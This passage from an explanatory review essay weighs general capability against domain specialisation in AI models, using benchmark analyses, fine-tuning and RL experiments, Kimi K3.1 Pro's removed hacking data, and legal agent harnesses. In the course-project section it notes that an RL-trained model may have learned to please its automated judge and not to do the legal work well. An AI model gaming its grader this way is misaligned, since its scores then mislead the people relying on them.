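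Predicting missing scores is a more convincing test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible scores, then hid some and predicted them from the rest. With results from five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Predictions were best when each model was described by two numbers. One reflects overall strength, and the other contrasts performance on coding and long documents with performance on competition mathematics and web research. They cite work linking this second number to how much a model had trained on the kind of task being tested, which is what p is meant to capture.

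Benchmarks based on paid work bear more directly on adaptation, and Zhu examined four, including GDPval (a set of professional assignments) and Terminal-Bench (a test of command-line work). These four did not form a separate dimension. Zhu then hid the scores on each of the four in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The eleven included the other three work benchmarks, so it isn't clear how well academic tests alone would have predicted the scores.

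### Epoch AI's index and "Claudiness"

The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the Rasch model but uses a whole benchmark's score in place of a single answer:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The estimated capability is 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

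Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The index also predicted models' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

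The errors show some specialisation by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software faults, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in much the same data. The largest dimension captured only about half of the variation, perhaps because its benchmarks were more varied, including video questions and a factory-building game. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it did relatively well at agentic work and relatively poorly at vision and very hard mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name. This pattern matches Anthropic's known priorities, so it probably resulted from deliberate training.

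### The router study

Companies that use several models must choose which one answers each question. Software called a router can make this choice automatically, usually to save money by sending easy questions to cheap models. If models specialise, a router should also send legal questions to the model that is best at law. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested whether matching questions to specialised models would help. They ran 26 models on 800 questions in eight equal categories: coding, instruction following, knowledge, mathematics, question answering, office work, tool use and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

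The Rasch model fitted their results well. When the team sorted the questions into ten bands by difficulty, each model's success rate in each band was close to the prediction. This does not rule out specialisation, because a band can mix questions from every field. The team therefore added p·f, with up to eight entries each in p and f. The prediction error, measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, fell only from 0.27 to 0.24. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 76% to 79%. Even this overstates what a router could gain, because the team estimated each question's features partly from other models' answers to it, while a real router has only the question.

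Wang and colleagues also tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None did better than choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same total cost. This result is weaker evidence about specialisation, because many of the routers chose among models that cost too much for their quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so even perfect routing could have helped little.

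The study includes two exceptions. In SPROUT, an older collection of 13 more varied models and 44,241 questions, choosing a model by the question's source worked better than choosing by its difficulty. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that specialisation can matter when a router chooses among frontier models. The formula predicts this, because frontier models differ so little in θ that a small degree of specialisation is enough to change their ranking.

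An average over 26 models could also hide a single strong specialist. One model's answers in one category make up only 100 of the study's 20,800 results, or about 0.5%. If the specialisation term cut the error on those answers from 1.0 to 0.3, the overall average error would fall by only 0.003. The study's small improvement therefore means that specialisation is weak across these models as a group. It does not measure how much a model trained for one profession could gain, and none of the 26 was such a model.

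### ELBench: a sample with two specialised models

*ELBench* compares seven general models with two specialised ones: InnoSpark-235B, which its developers trained further for education, and Safe-InnoSpark, a version with extra safety training. All nine took the same four groups of tests. The general capability group has 894 questions on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and the safety group has 1,000 on topics such as refusing harmful requests. The basic education group has 45 longer tasks, including lesson planning and tutoring a simulated student. The last group, "high-level cultivation", has 1,000 tasks that test educational judgement, for example by asking which response would best support a struggling pupil.

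| | General capability | Safety | Basic education | High-level cultivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general models, range | 83.2–93.4 | 70.2–89.7 | 79.2–94.6 | 69.5–75.3 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 74.2 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 65.9 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 68.0 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 65.2 |

The specialised models came sixth and seventh of nine in basic education and last in educational judgement. They also had the two lowest overall scores, but Safe-InnoSpark came third on safety. General models had caught up with the pair on education within months.

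The scores suggest that the specialised training had some effect. InnoSpark-235B was 14 points below the average general model in general capability but less than 2 points below it in basic education, where it beat two of the seven general models. The extra training may have made up for a weak base model. Alternatively, basic teaching tasks may depend less on general capability, and the scores are rough because there were only 45 of these tasks. ELBench did not test the model from which InnoSpark started, so separating these explanations would take an experiment that keeps the base model the same.

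InnoSpark's result on educational judgement is harder to excuse, because this ability is close to what the developers wanted to improve. The ELBench paper suggests that the benefits of specialised training last best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, code or clinical diagnosis. There is no agreed standard for the best response to a struggling pupil, so training has no clear target. On the multiple-choice questions, general and specialised models often chose the same wrong option.

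A single ability score per model could not produce one of ELBench's results. Across the nine models, safety scores had a strong negative correlation (−0.83) with basic education scores. The American models refused 40% to 50% of the requests that should be refused under the benchmark's criteria, while three of the four Chinese general models refused at least 94%. The difference was largest for content that is sensitive specifically in China, so it probably reflects what each developer trained its model to refuse more than how capable the models are. In the formula, this is a large p, and it appeared where developers had pursued different goals.

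### What a sample of generalists leaves out

Nearly all the models in these samples are generalists, and their developers train them on similar data for similar uses, so the specialisation term can't detect any specialisation they share. If every developer trains heavily on coding, and every model has the same large p for it, then p·f is the same for every model on a given coding question. The formula would fit equally well if the models had no specialisation and the question were easier, with a difficulty of d − p·f. A small estimated p in these studies therefore means that models lean in similar directions, and training for a field may still have a large effect.

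Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, which adds to the impression of a single ability. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own data, in which the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. In Zhu's sample, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, that factor's share of the variation in scores fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the true fall could be zero. The trend includes real progress, so removing it also removes some of what people mean by general capability.

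Epoch AI describes two possible causes of a dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since heavy work on agentic coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI finds stronger evidence for it in the large sums developers spend on training tasks for particular industries, but that training might also improve other skills.

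The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for a better general model. In a deep world, the next model will be better at a company's work even if the model's developer has never thought about that field. In a contingent world, it will improve mainly where the developer has worked to improve it, and a company with unusual work may have to do the training itself. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data included.

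Specialised training had a large effect in some cases outside these samples. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on revisions to mobile network standards, and it beat GPT-4o at finding weaknesses in those standards. This shows that p can be large enough to overcome a big difference in general capability, but the result may not carry over to most work, because mobile network standards are a narrow field with a large public record of corrections.

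The samples contain even less evidence about local information. Benchmark designers need questions that any model can attempt, so they either supply the necessary facts or rely on public knowledge. If a benchmark asked about one company's unwritten approval rules, every model without access to them would fail, and the questions would have a very high difficulty, d, in the Rasch model. Giving all the models the rules would lower d and leave the differences in θ unchanged. Local information could therefore determine whether a model is useful to a company without affecting its rank among other models.

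## Experiments that change the model's weights

ELBench did not include InnoSpark's base model, but other researchers have tested models before and after domain training. If specialisation is the bottleneck, the trained version should clearly outperform its base model, and that advantage should remain when researchers give the same training to a stronger base model.

### Medical models and the general models behind them

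By 2024 several groups had continued the pre-training of general models on public biomedical text, and they typically reported better results on medical questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven such medical language models with their base models, using three worked examples in each prompt. The medical model did better in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the other 49.8% were statistical ties. Jeong (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the study to ten medical models and to questions about clinical notes. On the notes, the medical models did better in 26.7% of the comparisons and worse in 56.7%. Fine-tuning both the medical and base models on the questions did not give the medical models a consistent lead. Jeong suggests that general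 models may already contain a lot of medical knowledge, in which case training them on more public medical text adds little.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) found another medical model that did worse than its general counterpart, and also examined what had changed inside it. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version that its developers had trained further on medical data. In one test, the models chose among five possible definitions for a term in a patient's record. In the other, they decided whether a term was jargon, meaning that a layperson was unlikely to understand it.

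| Test | Questions | Score from guessing | General Llama | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognising jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The two-point difference on definitions could be due to chance. The difference on recognising jargon is too large for that, but it is weak evidence about medical knowledge. Of the 368 questions that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were ordinary words it labelled as jargon. Of the 197 that only general Llama got wrong, 196 were jargon it took for ordinary words. Medical training had apparently made the model more likely to call a word jargon, and the model was also overconfident in its answers. Keng and Sun then froze the model and adjusted only how much each internal component counted towards the answer, which closed the gap. The knowledge was therefore probably still there, and the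 training had mainly disturbed how the model used it. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not apply to newer training methods.

Medical training did help in one part of *MedMeta*, where models had to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The models worked first from the title alone and then with the abstracts of the pooled studies. Three AI judges scored their conclusions from 0 to 5.

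| Model | Title only | With the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B (general) | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical version of Gemma) | 2.17 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3 8B (general) | 2.27 | 2.72 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 (general) | 2.90 | 3.16 |

MedGemma outscored Gemma by 0.40 points without the abstracts and by 0.14 with them, though the smaller lead was not statistically significant. People with medical backgrounds also graded 20 of the meta-analyses and found no significant difference in either setting. However, their estimates of the lead, 0.43 and 0.15, were almost the same as the AI judges', so the sample was probably too small to detect the difference. Giving Gemma the abstracts raised its score by 0.81 points, twice as much as the medical training did. The choice of base model also mattered. Qwen3 8B, with less than a third of MedGemma's parameters and no medical specialisation, did about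 as well as MedGemma in both settings.

### Where domain training helped

Domain training can work well when the test closely follows the training material. In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026) built a series of fitness models called FitOne from Qwen3 models. They continued pre-training on a 30-billion-token mixture of fitness and general text, then fine-tuned the models on worked examples, and finally applied RL. They tested the models on two American certification exams, one for exercise physiologists and one for strength coaches. They also repeated the whole process on five base models, so their results show whether the gains persist when the base model is stronger.

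| Base model | Physiologist exam, before and after | Gain | Strength coach exam, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.35 → 52.40 | 5.05 | 63.80 → 65.15 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.59 → 56.79 | 5.20 | 69.64 → 78.51 | 8.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.42 → 64.30 | 5.88 | 74.10 → 80.65 | 6.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.85 → 76.35 | 6.50 | 78.20 → 83.68 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.51 → 73.15 | 10.64 | 76.66 → 86.40 | 9.74 |

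The last model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Among the other four, the gain on the physiologist exam grew with size, even though the larger models had fewer errors to correct. Training removed about 10% of the 4B model's errors and 22% of the 32B model's. On the strength coach exam, the gain was largest for the 8B model and declined at larger sizes.

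The final score still depended heavily on the base model. On the physiologist exam, the 32B model with no fitness training beat the trained 14B model by more than five points. On the strength coach exam, the trained 8B model matched the untrained 32B model. Some newer and larger general models also scored nearly as high as the trained 32B model. Qwen3.5-Flash scored 75.05 on the physiologist exam, 1.3 points behind it, and Doubao-Seed-2-Lite was one point behind it on the strength coach exam.

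The test favours FitOne because its training text included the exercise guidelines of the American College of Sports Medicine, which also certifies the physiologists. Zhao and colleagues did not give the untrained models the same books to consult, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required training. Some of the gain may also come from general improvement rather than specialisation, since the training data included general material and scores on general benchmarks rose by 1.7 to 4.1 points.

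Training on domain text may be more useful when labelled examples are scarce. In Meher's comparison of classifiers for terrorist attacks, the model pre-trained on texts about conflict was about four points more accurate than the fine-tuned general model, but the two were almost equal on common kinds of attack. On bombings, the conflict model had an F1 score (which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96, and the general model had 0.95. The general model was slightly ahead on kidnappings. The conflict model did better on hijackings, barricade sieges and unarmed assaults. The training data held only 613 hijackings, compared with 83,710 bombings.

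These three rare kinds of attack account for fewer than 2% of the test incidents, so missing them explains at most half of the gap in accuracy. False alarms may explain some of the rest. When training the general model, Meher gave each hijacking about 136 times the weight of a bombing so that the model would not miss rare events, and this could have made it report them too often.

Fine-tuning on very little data can make a model perform worse. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from one domain. Llama 3 8B lost 18.8 points on a test of reading contracts, and Qwen3-8B lost 7.9 points on a financial test. The paper attributes this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small training set and overwrites knowledge it already had. Adding 9,000 general examples usually helped, but for Qwen3-8B, adding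 randomly chosen ones cut a 14.2-point gain on questions about privacy to 1.6 points. A disappointing fine-tuning result may therefore reflect poor training data more than any limit on specialisation.

### The same training on weaker and stronger models

On the physiologist exam, FitOne's larger models mostly gained more than its smaller ones from the same training, which suggests that specialisation complements general capability, although results from experiments in other fields conflict with this.

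Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. The training data covered 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B typically gave a probability of 48% to the choice a person made, and Qwen3-14B gave it 52%. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 59% and 60%, which reduced the larger model's advantage from about four percentage points to about one.

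Model size mattered again in eighteen experiments that were not in the training data. A tenfold increase in the size of Qwen3 reduced prediction error by 0.118 before fine-tuning and by 0.104 after it, so fine-tuning hardly reduced the advantage of a larger model. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning had substituted for general capability on familiar tasks but not on new ones. The models may also have performed similarly on familiar tasks partly because people's choices in the experiments were somewhat random, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

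*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning could not supply general knowledge that the base model lacked, in tests of 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models that choose among fixed options. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model from 22.2% to 60.5% at sorting bank customers' questions by topic, partly because it taught the model to answer in the required format. The larger model gained little outside the domains its training covered.

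In other experiments, larger models gained more. *S0 Tuning* (2026) trains only the starting state of a model's recurrent layers, which carry information forward as the model reads. This raised the score of a 0.8-billion-parameter model by 2.6 points and that of a 9-billion-parameter model by 44.0 points. The larger model had scored only 32.1% before training, and the paper suggests that it had abilities it was not yet using. If so, the training mostly brought out existing general capability.

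In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages. One version of each model was trained on pages about every subject, and three others were each trained on pages about a single subject (law, medicine or accounting). All versions had the same computing budget. On Brazilian professional exams, the models trained on the matching subject did better at every size. Their advantage in computing efficiency grew with size, although the researchers had expected specialisation to matter less in larger models. The 14-billion-parameter legal model needed 4.3 times less computation than the version trained on all subjects, and still predicted the correct answers better. The experiment shows that domain text was a better use of a fixed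 training budget than general text. It did not test whether a company would gain more by spending that budget on a stronger base model instead.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* suggests that larger models may gain more from specialisation, at least when it happens early. The benefit of including domain data in pre-training grew with model size and was greatest at 3 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that larger models more easily memorise a small domain dataset when it appears only in fine-tuning, so they gain more when it is mixed with other text in pre-training. Companies that adapt already trained models cannot use this method.

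The trend was less regular in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026). Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, then merged each trained model with its original version to preserve its ability to follow instructions. On multiple-choice medical questions, the largest relative gain was in the largest Qwen2.5 model tested (7 billion parameters) but in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion).

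The team also compared each trained model with the next larger general model. An AI judge compared pairs of answers, and its preferences were converted into a score where 0.5 means the two models are equal. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score against the 14-billion-parameter model from 0.26 to 0.46, but raised Qwen2.5-3B's score against the 7-billion-parameter model only from 0.07 to 0.16. The larger model stayed ahead both times, even though it had not received the German medical training.

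The judge's preferences were also an unreliable sign of medical knowledge. They reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept improving until training ended. A company that stops training when its judges stop noticing improvements may therefore stop before the model has learned the facts, even if it already sounds like a specialist.

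These experiments probably disagree partly because their training supplied different things. A strong base model has little to gain from learning an answer format, or a pattern it can already partly predict. It may gain more from specialised facts, because larger models store and use them better. Forgetting was no easier to avoid in larger models. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026), a method for limiting forgetting preserved 4.8 points more general performance than ordinary fine-tuning on finance at 1.7 billion parameters, and 5.0 points more at 4 billion. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have trillions, so the trends may not continue to the frontier.

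### What pass@k measures

The training in most of these experiments consisted of text or worked examples. RL could in principle add more, because a model that makes its own attempts might find solutions nobody has shown it. To test this, researchers compare how many problems a model can solve with one attempt and with many. They use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

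pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers do not know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain no correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while pass@1 is 20%. A benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

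RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose RL makes a model much better at solving problem A, but the model no longer finds a solution to problem B that it used to find on rare attempts.

| | Success per attempt, A | Success per attempt, B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems. After RL, it solves only problem A, no matter how many attempts it gets.

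### Whether RL adds new skills

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Across several model families, the RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models did better with many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Distillation did add new ways of reasoning, which came from the stronger teacher model.

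A high score over many attempts can overstate what a base model knows. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. This matters less for coding problems, because guessing is much less likely to produce a working program.

A model that finds a solution once in 256 attempts is also of little use to a company that cannot tell which attempt is correct. In the invented example, RL almost triples the chance that the first answer is right, which most users would consider a large improvement. If Yue and colleagues are right, adapting a model with RL is still worthwhile, but a company has to start with a base model that can sometimes do the work.

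*ProRL* (2025) argued the opposite, that prolonged RL can expand a model's reasoning ability. Later work examined individual problems, because losses on some problems can offset gains on others in an average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them during RL. The model learned to solve some of them, but as training continued, it became unable to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

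A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 in a row. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore be ones the model could already solve occasionally, and RL made it succeed more often. Giving the untrained model another 256 attempts at the same problems would show how many it could solve by chance.

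*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making familiar steps more reliable can create a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes all 20 in 0.08% of attempts, so even 256 attempts will usually all fail. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time without having learned any new step. The paper also found that RL can make a model worse at particular problems, including single steps, while its average score rises.

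By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the result of RL depends on how well the base model can already do the task. If the model often succeeds, RL mainly makes it more consistent. If the task is at the edge of its ability, RL may produce something new. If it never produces a correct answer, methods that learn only from successful attempts cannot make progress. Qu's experiments with five-digit strings fit this account, because RL helped only the models that already produced occasional correct answers.

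Researchers still disagree about how far RL can teach models completely new skills. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews experiments in which RL taught models to combine skills from pre-training, but says that this question remains open. Before paying for RL, a company can check whether it is likely to help by having the base model try the company's tasks many times. A few successes are a good sign. If there are none, the company probably needs worked examples, a stronger teacher or a better base model.

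### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported the reverse experiment, in which it removed one domain's data from a model's training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of the company's Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of domains. The company planned to release the weights and did not want them to extend the limits of AI hacking. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the RL tasks but kept general coding skills.

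Moonshot tested the models on finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the tests used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, and a model had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
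|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, without the cyber data | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version trained with the cyber data | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro scored about 48 points higher than K3 even without the removed data, and including the data added another 9.5 points. This looks like strong evidence that hacking ability comes mostly from general capability, but the data look more important when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% without them. The gain in points is small partly because a model that already solves more than 80% of the tasks has fewer than 20 points left to gain.

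The 48 points also cannot be credited to general capability alone. K3.1 Pro had far more post-training than K3, much of it in coding. Finding faults in a large program is one of the skills needed to exploit them, so general coding tasks may have worked as specialised training for hacking. The company also made its cuts after K3's original pre-training, so they could not remove what the model had already learned about security. Any filter will also miss some relevant material.

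K3's own results are evidence against a single general ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in hacking and mathematics. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by British and American government institutes that found the same weakness in hacking. K3 therefore lacked something that the popular benchmarks did not measure, and the later training supplied much of it. It could have been skill at long technical tasks in general, or practice at work close to hacking.

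Moonshot could better separate these explanations by training two more versions of K3.1 Pro, one without the additional coding tasks and one without the additional tasks in unrelated fields. If hacking scores fell only in the version without the coding tasks, the improvement would have come from practice on related tasks. If they also fell in the version without the unrelated tasks, general capability would be a more likely explanation.

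## Experiments that leave the weights alone

If instructions, documents and a harness improve a model's results as much as training does, the base model probably already had the necessary skills, and specialisation is not the bottleneck. Legal work allows a fairly direct comparison because researchers have tried both approaches on the same tasks.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Each task gives an agent a folder of client files and an instruction of about fifty words, like one a partner might give a junior lawyer, and the agent must produce a finished document. In one example, a buyer is about to pay $458 million for a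 fictional software company. The agent must find every contract clause that the change of ownership would trigger, then write a memo that rates the risks and recommends what to do. The folder contains eight important contracts and other papers that may be irrelevant.

Lawyers wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task, and an AI judge checks the document against them. The memo has 57 criteria, which cover nine legal problems that Harvey planted in the files. One criterion requires the memo to point out that a licence would stop being exclusive, and another requires it to add up the total financial exposure. The criterion-pass rate is the share of all criteria that a model meets. The all-pass rate, Harvey's main measure, is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion. Harvey argues that a report covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms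 of the deal. LAB has since grown to 1,749 tasks, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*.

A model's criterion-pass rate can be far higher than its task-completion rate. In November 2026 the best model in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. LAB has about 60 criteria per task, so if failures were spread at random, the model would complete 0.963^60, or about 10%, of the tasks. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster in some tasks, leaving others with none. At a criterion-pass rate of 85%, the same calculation gives 0.006%.

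Faulty criteria also lower scores more under strict grading. Vals AI uses a private set of 120 tasks, from which Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could meet. If each belonged to a different task, they would have made 14% of the tasks impossible to complete while lowering the criterion-pass rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The all-pass rate does little to distinguish weaker models. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an independent version of LAB with a simpler harness, in which 13 of 28 models completed no tasks. Rankings also depend on the set-up. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in that version in July, while the later Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 37th of 44 in Vals AI's version in November. The two versions also use different judges and rules, so the difference in harnesses may not be the reason.

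### A legal harness for a small model

In spring 2026, two Stanford students used LAB for a course project. They worked with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, and set aside 188 tasks for the final test. Harvey's plain harness gives the model its files and checks the form of its output, but does not plan the legal work. The students' legal harness also identifies the type of job first, such as drafting or comparing contracts. The model then has to link each finding to a source document, record its findings and calculations before it writes, and correct specific parts of its draft.

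The students also tried to train this way of working into the model, so that it would no longer need the legal harness. They fine-tuned it on records of work done in that harness, and tried two forms of distillation in which the teacher was a model using the harness. Finally, they used RL, with this reward for each attempt:

reward = 0.8 × (share of criteria met) + 0.2 if the attempt met every criterion

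| Model | Criteria met, plain harness | Criteria met, legal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 69.1% |
| After fine-tuning on records from the legal harness | 39.9% | 62.7% |
| After distillation on the teacher's attempts | 37.2% | not reported |
| After distillation on its own attempts | 45.9% | not reported |
| After RL | 67.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5, untrained by the students | 85.5% | 75.6% |

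The harness raised the untrained Qwen's score by almost 29 points without changing its weights. In the plain harness, RL raised Qwen's score by 27 points, while fine-tuning on the records added nothing. The fine-tuned model could follow the legal procedure when the harness guided it, but did not reproduce it without that guidance.

The gap of less than two points between RL and the legal harness is probably noise. The students calculated standard errors of under half a point, but they treated all 11,151 criteria as independent. About 59 criteria apply to each task, and an agent that never produces its document fails nearly all of them at once. The students also reported no result for the RL-trained model in the legal harness, so it isn't clear whether the two gains would add up.

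A better base model helped more than either method. GPT-5.5 in the plain harness scored 16 points higher than Qwen's best result, although it scored almost 10 points lower in the legal harness. *TransHarness* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain how one harness can have opposite effects:

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

Here p is the success rate before the change, r is the share of failures that the new harness fixes, and q is the share of successes that it spoils. If the legal harness fixed about 63% of failed criteria and spoiled about 22% of those already met, that would produce both results, because Qwen had many failures to fix and GPT-5.5 had many successes to lose. The students did not report the real rates, and it is easy to choose two rates that fit two results. Still, the example shows that the harness could have lowered GPT-5.5's score without spoiling a larger share of its successes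 than of Qwen's. For the harness to help GPT-5.5 at all, r would have to be almost six times q.

The comparison also put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because the students had developed the legal harness by automatic search on Qwen3.5-9B. A harness fitted to GPT-5.5 might have helped it. Some of Qwen's gain came from the capability of Codex, the coding agent that corrected each version of the harness during the search.

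This was a course project with only two models, and its only grader was GPT-5.4-mini, an automated judge that the students chose for its low cost. The same judge supplied the reward for RL, so the model may have learned partly to produce whatever that judge scores highly. No version of Qwen completed any of the 188 tasks in full, which is unsurprising at a criterion-pass rate of 69%, but it means a lawyer would have had to correct every document.

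By contrast, Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that a larger model, GLM-5.1, scored about the same after improvements to the harness, and that RL then raised its criterion-pass rate from 85.3% to 91.3%. Most other models did gain from the harness improvements alone, according to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*. Applied Compute sells RL training, but the result is a reason not to assume that a harness can always replace it.

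### Whether stronger models gain less from a harness

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models of middling capability gained most from harness updates. Agents attempted a series of tasks while another model updated the harness based on the results, mainly by writing skill files, which are reusable instructions that an agent can load when needed. On the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, the weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, the stronger Qwen3-235B gained 19.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Each figure is the best result from three models that wrote updates, so it somewhat overstates the typical gain.

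Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, more than Opus, but it loaded the skill files in only 25% of cases, compared with about 96% for strong models. Even when it loaded them, it followed them less and less as the task went on. The harness contained useful instructions that the model lacked the ability to use.

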